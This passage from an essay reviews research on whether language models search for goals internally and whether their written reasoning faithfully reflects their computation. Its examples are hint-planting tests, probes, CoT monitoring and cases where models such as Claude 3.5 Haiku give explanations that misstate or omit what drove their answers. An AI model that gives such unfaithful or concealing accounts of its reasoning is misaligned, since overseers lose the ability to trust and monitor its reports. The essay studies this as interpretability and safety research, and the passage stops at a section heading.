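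In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for more specific contents and combined this search with behavioural tests. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a square grid to a goal, one step at a time. The model acted as an assistant with a task rather than a character in a story, though the task is quite like Mara's. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes. The model always saw the whole grid as text.

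The model took an optimal step about 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model didn't seem to depend on one familiar layout. It also handled a grid where it first had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from texts about games that keys are worth having.

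They next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's hidden states just before it began to reason. A probe with one hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a simpler linear probe identified only 39% on the grids where the first did best. The reconstructions were blurry and usually marked several squares around the goal's true position, but their single best guess was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

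Some of the model's mistakes might have been sensible steps toward a goal that it had slightly misplaced. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been right on the reconstructed one. However, the model's steps were optimal on the reconstructed grid only 82.5% of the time, compared with about 87% on the real one, so the real grid still predicted its steps better. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the match, but some of that improvement is automatic, because more steps then count as right.

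Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. It got the first step right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five steps right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The hidden states evidently contained some information about later steps, but this is far from finding a procedure that compares routes.

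### From reading to changing

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a network uses the information the probe reads. The prompt contains the positions of Mara's three stops, so the hidden states probably contain them too. A powerful enough probe could compute the length of BAC from those positions itself. It would then output "14" even if the network had run T and never added anything up.

Keeping a probe simple makes it less likely that the probe works out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Arghal and colleagues varied the size of their plan-reading probe and found that the largest wasn't consistently the best, which suggests that the probe wasn't just solving the maze. But even information that is easy to read could be a by-product that later parts of the network don't use.

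To find out whether the network uses this information, one has to change it and see what happens. Arghal and colleagues did this with *activation patching*, copying hidden states from runs where the model or its goal was on a different square into the original run. If the model used the information at the patched place, it should have acted as though it or its goal had moved. Patching one layer at the tokens where the probes had read the grid didn't change the model's choice of steps. The choice changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, and only at the tokens of the grid itself or the last token before the step.

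Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is much like giving the model another grid to read, so the result is weak evidence about where or how the model uses its map. Arghal and colleagues call the causal link an open challenge. The model may still use the map despite the failed patches, since it could use copies in several places, and changing one would then have little effect. Researchers have found such a link in at least one simpler case. Li and colleagues, whose earlier work Arghal and colleagues cite, studied a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that its representation of the board affected its predictions.

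For Mara, the right changes could distinguish all three routines. The table shows the route each would produce on the first street if someone could find and alter one number in the network's hidden states.

| Change to the hidden states | S | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BAC | BAC | BAC |
| Total for BAC raised from 14 to 25 | ABC | BAC | BAC |
| Distance from Mara to B raised from 3 to 9 | ABC | CAB | BAC |

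Raising the total makes S choose the next shortest route, ABC, at 18. It has no effect on H or T, which don't use totals, even if a probe can read one from them. If the distance to B is raised instead, S recalculates the two routes that start at B, which become 20 and 26, and again chooses ABC. For H, the eastern end is now nearer, at 8, so it starts there and sweeps west. T uses neither number, so it still gives BAC.

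The second change affects both S and H, so by itself it would show only that the network uses distances. To show that the network compares whole routes, one would also need its new choice to match the one that the altered totals predict. A real experiment would be much harder, because nobody would know in advance which numbers to change, or whether the network stores anything as simple as a total. A change might also put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself, where its behavior would be little evidence of how it normally works. Still, a series of changes with the effects in the S column would be far better evidence of search than any number of well-chosen routes on ordinary streets.

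### Is there a fact about what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that we can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking inside. Their main objection to behavioural measures is that the same behaviour fits goals described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could run more tests, but for each goal that fits the results there will be a slightly more detailed one that fits them too.

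Mara has the same problem. If she always walks at the same speed, the shortest route is also the quickest, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both goals the same score. Looking inside the network might not help. If we found S, its six totals would be numbers without units, and on a street without hills or traffic they could stand for distance or time equally well.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that anyone who looks inside must assume a goal has a recognizable form there, whereas different systems, or even different parts of one system, could pursue the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because raw weights are much harder to interpret than the hidden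 states a network computes as it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the kind of probe they used could explain the result.

They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse could learn to find cheese while representing only something yellow. They cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, apparently without needing a representation of the goal. They conclude that a measurement describes how well a system fits the model we have chosen for it, not a property the system has on its own. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behavior develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

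Rajcic and Søgaard consider the reply to their argument that these measures are useful even if the assumptions behind them are rough. They are open to this, as long as people state the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. A further defense is that the scores, like a car's speed, are matters of fact once we choose what to measure against. For the two utility functions and six routes chosen here, distance scores 1.79 nats as a predictor of Mara's choices, and her stated rule scores 0.29. An observer with other interests could compare a different pair of goals, but would get the same scores for this pair.

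Their objections to looking inside are strongest against a single probe meant to recognize goals in every system. A mesa-optimizer needs only a search and some standard that the search uses, and it doesn't matter if another network searches differently. The mouse that looks for something yellow fits the 2019 definition quite well. If it plans its route by searching for yellow things, its mesa-objective is something yellow, and it would pursue a yellow sponge just as eagerly. The maze agent that learned to look for red things instead of doors shows the same kind of mismatch.

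The point about detail is harder to answer. We may be able to show that a network compares six totals but not whether it is minimizing distance or time. This leaves us unsure how to describe the objective, but it doesn't give us a reason to doubt that there is one.

### When the street changes

A hill on the street would make the difference between distance and time matter, and a free tram would do the same for the difference between S, H and T. Suppose the tram runs between B and C on the first street, cutting the walk between them from 11 units to 1. The route ABC becomes 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, the shortest of the six, while BAC is still 14. S would switch to ABC, provided it gets the length of each leg from the story and doesn't just subtract one position from another. H would still go to the nearer end and sweep across, and T would still look up the same three positions and find BAC. The tram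 in effect turns the street into a loop, and loops can also defeat someone who follows the left wall to get out of a maze.

Someone who knew only Mara's earlier choices would expect her to take the tram, because "minimizes distance" had been right every time. That prediction is wrong if the network runs H or T. For ordinary streets the behavioral description is enough, and it is much easier to get. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure covers only the range of situations in which one observes the system, and that a goal could predict behavior well there and fail elsewhere. They suggest that looking inside could give results that hold up better when the situation changes, but they consider behavioral methods more practical for now.

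*Behavior versus structure* makes the stronger claim that agent-like structure implies agent-like behavior in general, whereas agent-like behavior on some inputs needn't carry over to others. It concludes that the structure is what makes a system dangerous. The point about behavior seems right, but the claim about structure is too strong for a language model. The model might run S only in stories about couriers, or another part of the network might override the result. Finding S would tell us what the search would choose on a street with a tram, but to predict the model's behavior we would also have to know when the network runs the search and whether it acts on the result.

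One could also write the tram into the story and see which way Mara goes. If she took ABC, that would count against H and T in their present form, although a larger table with entries for trams would pass this test too. It is hard to know which changes to try, because a street can be altered in endless ways and most of them wouldn't distinguish between the routines. A researcher who had found H's comparison of two distances in the hidden states would know to look for a street where the nearer end is the wrong place to start.

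## In what ways can a written deliberation be unfaithful?

So far Mara has explained her route in one line. Suppose the network instead has her work it out on the page. On the first street she lists the six orders, adds up the legs of each, writes that BAC is the shortest at 14, and sets off for B. If the network can't do all these sums at once in its hidden states, it needs the written list. Later forward passes can read every total it has written, so the pass that produces her choice only has to find the smallest of six numbers.

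We could check this by stopping the network just before Mara chooses, changing "14" to "24" in her list, and letting it continue. If the network relies on the list, she should now take ABC, whose total of 18 is now the smallest. Her deliberation is then faithful, because the written steps produced the choice.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what makes an assistant's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, faithful. Replacing any step with its opposite must affect the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning and not on a hidden factor, and the reasoning must include every critical cause of the answer. They also ask for sound logic, though not strictly, since a model can itself reason badly. If Mara adds up a route wrongly and walks further because of it, her list may still faithfully record how she chose.

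### Four failures on one street

Mara's list may be *idle*. In that case, she writes the same sums, but the hidden states had fixed the route as BAC before she began, and she still goes to B first after we change 14 to 24. Any search for a short route took place in the hidden states, without using her sums. Sometimes a model's own error reveals this without our having to edit anything. Drawing on Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so the 13 didn't come from the written step.

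The text can also affect the choice even if its meaning plays no role. Suppose Mara talks about the weather for three sentences and then picks BAC. Without those sentences the network gives her a longer route, but three sentences about her boots work just as well. Every extra token adds hidden states that later tokens can draw on, so the network may be comparing routes there while the words are only filler. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in 2024 that this is possible by training networks to solve hard algorithmic problems after a row of meaningless dots, which the networks couldn't do when they had to answer at once. The networks learned this only with specially designed training, so ordinary language models may not do it. If one did, its search would be hidden, but deleting the text would still disrupt it.

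A written deliberation can also omit an influence. Imagine that the network would have written BAC, but an innkeeper tells Mara that couriers here usually take CAB. Mara then takes CAB, and explains that she likes to get the longest leg over with first. The legs are 8, 6 and 5, for a total of 19, so her reason fits the route, but she doesn't mention the innkeeper's remark. The main danger here is that we get the objective wrong. There may well be a search, but if it scores routes partly by whether they agree with the innkeeper, a reader who believed Mara would attribute the wrong goal to it, whoever the search belongs to.

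Finally, the text may describe a search that never happened. Mara writes, "I went over every route in my head, and this is the shortest," but the network ran T and looked up BAC in its table. Neither the hidden states nor the page contains a comparison of routes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it had carried the 1 was also false, though the network did do a different kind of calculation. If Mara's search never happened, we have no reason to call either her or the network the optimizer of this choice.

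These failures can overlap, since an idle list may also leave out the innkeeper. They can also affect only part of a text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Ye and colleagues, which found that written reasoning has less and less influence on the answer after the first 70 to 85% of its length. Mara's answer might depend on her first four sums but not on the rest.

### Changing what is on the page

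In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced several ways of editing a model's written reasoning to check whether its answer changes. They cut the reasoning off early, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it, or replaced it with dots. Each edit can reveal a different failure. If a model gives the same answer after half its reasoning, the second half probably had no effect on the answer. Inserting a mistake tests whether the content of a step matters. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, so if the answer changes, the model was using something other than the meaning.

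How much the models' answers depended on their written reasoning varied a good deal from task to task, and also with model size. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), Lanham and colleagues tested models with 810 million to 175 billion weights, and one with 13 billion depended on its reasoning more than the smaller and larger ones did.

Inserting a mistake can make a text seem unused when the network is using it. If we write 24 after "3 + 5 + 6", the network may recompute the sum and have Mara ignore our number. She would still take BAC, even though the network had used the legs on her list. A better edit would change the legs as well as the total, but the network could still detect the error from the positions of the stops, which the story also gives.

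### Planting a hint

Researchers look for omitted influences by planting one in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often picked that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations argued for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this design compares similar cases in which the answer changes with the planted feature, while the explanations stay roughly the same and never mention it. The written reasoning therefore can't be the only thing that determines the answer.

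In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. Some were social, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Others put the answer in the question's metadata or in what looked like leaked grading code. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the same study also found that unfaithful texts were longer than faithful ones, and that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

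Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, they mentioned the hints that influenced them in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The kind of training and the model family predicted the rate better than size did. Models were least likely to mention hints that relied on their own earlier answer, doing so in 35.5% of cases. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

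These percentages are less exact than they look, because they depend on a judgment about what counts as mentioning a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on an expert's or user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore very weak evidence that they differ, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large for the choice of method to explain.

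The result also depends on which text researchers read. Many reasoning models write a long deliberation and then a separate answer for the user. In the companion study, Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Deliberation only | 55.4% |
| Deliberation and answer | 32.4% |
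| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models recognize the influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. That seems too strong, because an answer is much shorter than a deliberation and leaves out most of what the deliberation contains. The word search is also crude, since it misses paraphrases and counts words like "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons. Still, the table shows that an influence can be missing from one text and plain in another. If Mara thinks about the innkeeper's advice but tells him only that she likes long legs first, we would judge her differently depending on whether we counted her thoughts or her speech.

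All of these subjects were assistants answering exam questions. Omissions may mean less in fiction, because a novelist who had Mara list every influence on her choice would be writing badly. We could still run the same test on her by comparing stories with and without the innkeeper, but we should expect her to leave him out of her reasoning more often.

### Reading the answer before the text gets there

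Edits and hints test a model from the outside, whereas Boppana and colleagues used a probe to read the answer from the model's hidden states. They compared the probe with a second model that saw only the text. They also used a form of truncation, stopping the original model partway and making it answer at once.

They measured how fast the accuracy of both the probe and the second model rose as the reasoning went on, then took the difference between the two rates. A difference near 0 suggests that the reasoning revealed the answer about as fast as the network formed it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on questions that mostly need recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions, so that model seems to have written some reasoning it didn't need even on the hard questions.

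On 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. One of these questions was about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. This is about as close as the experiments come to Mara going down her list of routes after her choice was fixed. In another case, about the programming language Python, the probe's confidence in one answer was 90% until the text mentioned a difference between two versions of the language. Then the written answer and the probe's answer changed together.

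Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when a text seems to change direction, such as a reconsideration or a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of the steps in texts where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the others. They conclude that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. This is fair as a tendency, but a written "wait" doesn't guarantee uncertainty, because some appeared in texts where the probe was confident throughout. Reconsiderations also tended to follow changes in the probe's reading in some comparisons and to precede them in others.

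A test of early stopping supports the idea that much of this writing is idle. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy on recall questions with 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, an 80% threshold kept the same share of the accuracy with half the tokens. A probe may read information that the network doesn't use, but making the model answer early avoids this doubt because the answer comes from the network itself. On recall questions, these forced answers were also accurate early on.

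### Is leaving something out the same as getting it wrong?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's computation is too large to fit in a paragraph, so every explanation leaves things out. They gave three small models hints from a professor, from metadata or from black squares marking an option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every setting. They then tested the same ones in other ways.

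Replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. Another test adjusts a model's weights until it has unlearned a single step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer it gives without written reasoning changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way had a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Many texts that left out the hint therefore still mattered to the answer.

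Zaman and Srivastava also tried to separate the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let x be the question, c the reasoning a model writes for it, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Adding the hint gives a new prompt, x′, and new reasoning, c′, that doesn't mention the hint. Then

direct effect = average[p(x′, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = average[p(x, c′) − p(x, c)]

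The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the original question but substituting the reasoning the model wrote with the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. To test for an indirect effect in Mara's case, we would delete the innkeeper from the story but keep her paragraph about the longest leg. If she still set off for C, the innkeeper would have influenced her choice through the paragraph, even though it doesn't mention him.

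This is good evidence against the view that the choice is already made and such reasoning has no effect on it. But Mara's paragraph does argue for CAB, and the network may have followed that argument, so this isn't evidence that the words work like Pfau's dots. If the network did follow it, the text would really have caused her choice but would still leave out where the argument came from.

Their case that omissions are mostly incompleteness is weaker. If a text merely lacked room for the hint, they reason, then other attempts at the same question should sometimes mention it. Suppose a model follows the hint in n attempts and mentions it in c of them (now a number, not a text). The chance that k attempts drawn from the n include at least one mention is

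1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model with the professor's hint, this came close to 0.9 at k = 16, though the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, it hardly rose at all for the small models.

A high value here is compatible with a low rate of mentions. Suppose Mara follows the innkeeper in 32 versions of the story and credits him in only 4. One version chosen at random credits him 12.5% of the time, but a random set of 16 includes at least one mention about 95% of the time. The formula gives a rise with k whenever there are any mentions, though Zaman and Srivastava treat the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness. Their better argument is that the differences between hints suggest models can put some influences into words more easily than others. Even so, a reader usually has only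 one text, and a mention of the innkeeper in a different run wouldn't make that text more informative.

They also report that their automatic judge, which decided whether a text mentioned the hint, was right about 36% of the mentions it flagged and found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained no hint words and got similar results. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still a risk. That may be enough for someone monitoring an assistant, but the kind of unfaithfulness matters more than the amount when deciding who optimizes.

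### When the network has to write things down

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, objects to hint tests on different grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It points out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can take them in during a single forward pass and has no need to write about them. METR proposes treating written reasoning as a scratchpad and asking whether it shows the model's work when the model needs the scratchpad to do that work.

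METR gave three models difficult math questions they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers, some of which were hard to decode. It distinguishes *strict* faithfulness, where the model mentions that it used a clue, from *relaxed* faithfulness, where the model either mentions the clue or writes out every major step. In one example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model that claims to have dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, meets only the relaxed standard.

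In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without writing, METR found only three in which a model may have failed the relaxed standard, though many texts still failed the strict one. A second model, which saw the question and the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs where the clue was used and 96.2% of those where it wasn't. However, the models often ignored the clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make them cooperate, and this may also have made them write more openly.

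The relaxed standard is more useful for asking where a search took place. If Mara said that she had dreamed the distances but then compared all six totals on the page, and the network relied on those totals, her account of her method would be accurate even though she misreported where the distances came from.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. One of their harder hints gave the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. Models silently followed simple hints more often than they picked the same answers without a hint, by 3 percentage points for some models and 38 for GPT-5.5. For the harder hints, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that followed them usually wrote out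 the decoding. Dhoot and Hao note that this doesn't show the models were inclined to be open, because some may have been unable to decode the hint.

Some models also need to write more than others. Without writing out steps, Claude Opus 4.8 could do multiplications that almost none of the others could, while GPT-OSS-120B could decode almost nothing. The same list of sums could therefore help produce Mara's answer when one network writes it but play no part when a stronger network does, and we couldn't tell which by reading the story.

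Dhoot and Hao also found that models mostly wrote out their decoding even when they could have done it silently. So an idle text can still describe the right procedure. A network could run S in its hidden states and then have Mara add up the same six routes on the page. Her sums would play no part in her choice, but anyone who read them would learn the right objective.

### No sentence inside to copy

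All of this assumes that a written reason can match what happened in the hidden states. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, doubts that the hidden states contain anything a written reason could match. If we could walk around inside a network, she argues, we would find activations and circuits but not "a sentence-shaped reason waiting there to be transcribed". A system produces written reasoning when someone wants its behavior to make sense, and training rewards it for giving reasons that people find acceptable.

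A text can describe hidden states faithfully, even though she is right that it can't be a transcript of them. "The tide is coming in" is true of the sea, which contains no sentences. Barez and colleagues ask only for a correct *causal abstraction*, a simplified account that identifies the important causes and how they combine to produce the answer. If the network runs S, then "I compared the six lengths and took the smallest" is a correct abstraction, even though S consists only of numbers. We could test it by changing a total in the hidden states, as in the earlier experiment on Mara's three routines. "I start at the western end and work east" fails the same test, since S doesn't select routes by direction. Other reasons are too vague to test. If Mara writes that the route felt right, it is hard to think of a change to the hidden states that would prove her wrong.

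The lack of an agreed reference makes it hard to build a test set. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, call a model's internal reasoning unobservable, so they had two experts judge more than 1,000 texts by reading them. Of the texts the experts marked as unfaithful, about 42% seemed to justify an answer already chosen, and about 58% had steps that didn't connect to the question or the answer. The experts agreed closely, but they may have agreed on how the texts looked rather than on whether they were faithful. Disconnected steps might faithfully record a muddled computation, and a model might not have used a neat list of sums to reach its answer.

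Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) later used *FaithCoT-Bench* to test a method that does look inside the network. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* traces which parts of a network influence one another as it writes each sentence, and measures how far that pattern differs from the structure of the written reasoning. The method agreed with the experts' labels better than the alternatives they tried. But if it flagged a list like Mara's as idle and the experts had found the list convincing, the benchmark would count the flag as an error.

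## Has search been found in hidden states behind a different written story?

A character's explanation can be false even if the network never compared her options. So showing that Mara misdescribes her choice doesn't show that the network searched for her route. That requires evidence from the hidden states. The routine S, which adds up the length of each of the six routes and takes the shortest, is a good guide to what to look for.

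The network would have to represent at least two of the six orders as candidates before it settled on BAC. Each candidate would need a score that depends on an objective, and the network would have to use those scores to choose. Researchers should also be able to change each of these parts and predict the result. If they delete BAC, Mara should take ABC, the next shortest at 18. If they raise BAC's total from 14 to 17, she should still take BAC, but at 19 she should switch to ABC. If they reverse the objective, she should take CBA, the longest at 24.

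To count as search, a hidden process should evaluate its candidates, as S does when it adds up the legs of each route and compares the totals. Every forward pass of a language model ends with a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a simple rule can then pick the highest, but this isn't enough. If it were, a language model would be searching at every token, and an image classifier that scores a thousand labels would be searching too. The 2019 paper says that such classifiers generally don't optimize anything. A classifier doesn't score "cat" by working out how good an answer "cat" would be. The line between these cases and S isn't sharp.

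No published study seems to have shown all of this in a language model. Researchers have come closer with networks that play games.

### Networks that plan their moves

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, normally combines a network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which proposes a move in a single forward pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe of the network's hidden states could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. When the researchers altered the hidden states for particular squares, those for squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its present move.

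A player can look ahead along one promising line without comparing it with others, so Cruz asked whether the same network considers alternatives in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025). He found good evidence that it does, and evidence that it uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a great deal between positions. Neither study identifies scores that the network uses to choose between lines.

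In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned Sokoban from rewards alone. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can leave a box stuck for good. The network had no built-in search program or model of how the boxes move, but it runs the same layers several times before each move. Using probes, the researchers could read from its hidden states where it would later push the boxes. When they changed those states, the network's behavior changed to fit the new plan. It also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect if it was still improving its plan.

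Taufeeque and colleagues partly worked out the algorithm of a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). For each square, certain numbers in the hidden states stand for moving in a particular direction. The network extends these into paths, forward and backward, until they join. The size of the numbers determines which of two conflicting branches the network keeps, and when it backs up and tries something else.

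This network has most of what S has: competing candidates, numbers that work much like scores, and selection by those numbers. Unlike S, it plans for each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan and the scores, so it isn't obvious that so many local scores add up to one objective. Still, the network is a good example of training on reward producing something very like a search that nobody designed. But it writes no text, so it has no story about its choices that could be false.

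### Rhymes, sums and a helpful hint

Claude 3.5 Haiku does write explanations. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it in March 2025, so newer models may do more in their hidden states. Three of the cases they studied look like possible hidden searches.

The rhyme is the most promising example. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the network then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, a representation of the sound at the end of "grab it" activated representations of both "rabbit" and "habit", so the network had two candidate endings before it began the second line. The planned word "rabbit" also made the network more likely to write "like" earlier in the line, which prepares for a comparison.

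When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the network switched to "habit". This fits a search, since deleting BAC should likewise lead to ABC. The researchers could also replace both words with "green", a planned word from another poem, but the change had an effect only at the line break. This suggests that the network makes its plan there.

In a larger test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The network ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The representation therefore has a strong effect on the output, but the result is slight evidence against a search. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so if the network had scored candidate words, "green" should have scored lower than almost any word that does. Perhaps the injection was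 so strong that it overrode the scoring, or came after the scoring had finished. Or perhaps the network never scored the words and simply recalled some that had the right sound and fitted the carrot.

The researchers also injected different rhyme sounds, which is a bit like changing the objective. But a new sound would activate different words whether or not the network then compared them. A better test would keep both "rabbit" and "habit" active and change the strength of one in small steps, to see whether the line changes when the other word becomes the stronger one.

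In the second case, the network added 36 and 59 by two parallel pathways, while the assistant claimed to have carried the 1. The pathway for the last digit works like a small memorized table, with an entry for the fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network uses this entry in very different texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There it helped predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998.

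So the assistant's explanation of how it got the sum was false, but the hidden computation wasn't a search. The rough size and the last digit together left only 95, and nothing in the traced computation compared 95 with 85 or 105.

The third case concerns a hint. A user asks for the cosine of 23,423, multiplied by 5 and rounded down, and mentions having got 4 by hand. The assistant writes that the cosine is about 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4, and that the answer is therefore 4. The traced computation went in the opposite direction. The network took the user's 4, anticipated the multiplication by 5, and produced the 0.8 that would make the sum come out right. (The cosine is really about 0.76 if the number is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.)

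This case is the closest of the three to Mara's. The text presents a calculation that leads to a choice, but the network started from the choice and constructed a calculation to support it. The process even has something like a goal, since the intermediate number must lead to 4. But any cosine from 0.8 up to just under 1 would lead to 4, and there is no sign that the network evaluated more than one. Dividing 4 by 5 gives a suitable number directly, so no search is needed.

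| Case | Several candidates? | Scored by an objective? | Selected by score? | Do interventions fit a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | Yes, "rabbit" and "habit" | Not shown | Not shown | Partly: removing one word brings in the other |
| 36 + 59 | None found | No | No | They fit a stored table better |
| Hinted answer | None found | A target, but no scores | No | There are no rival candidates to test |

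Even the evidence from rhyme is limited, because the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed planned words in the rest, or the network may not always plan.

### Reading the words a network might say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), by some of the same researchers at Anthropic, looks inside a network in a different way. It tries to identify which concepts the network is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an assistant or continuing ordinary text.

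Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from a small change to a hidden state in the middle of the network. Later layers carry the change upward, and it slightly alters the final hidden states at the same token and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian gives the effect of every possible small change. On any one prompt, this matrix mostly reflects what the network is doing with that prompt, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

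J_ℓ = average[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the final hidden state at token t′, and t′ is either t itself or a later token. One can then translate any hidden state h_ℓ into words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) Wₒ)

The function norm rescales the vector, and Wₒ is the matrix the network uses to score its next token. The result is a ranked list of words that this hidden state tends to make the network output, now or later. The interesting words appear in the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers the list is mostly noise, and in the last few it just predicts the next token.

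The lens also assigns each word a direction in the space of hidden states. A small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can account for part of a hidden state, which Gurnee and colleagues call its *J-space* component. This component accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. To test whether the network uses it, the researchers can swap one word's direction for another's, leaving the rest unchanged.

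For example, they gave the network the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, so the network seems to have identified the animal first and then determined how many legs it has. If the swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", we would expect both swaps to work in the same layers.

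Some of these silent steps happen while the network writes about something else. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". But this calculation isn't search, because it takes two steps in a row with no alternatives to compare.

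### Does anything in the J-space compete?

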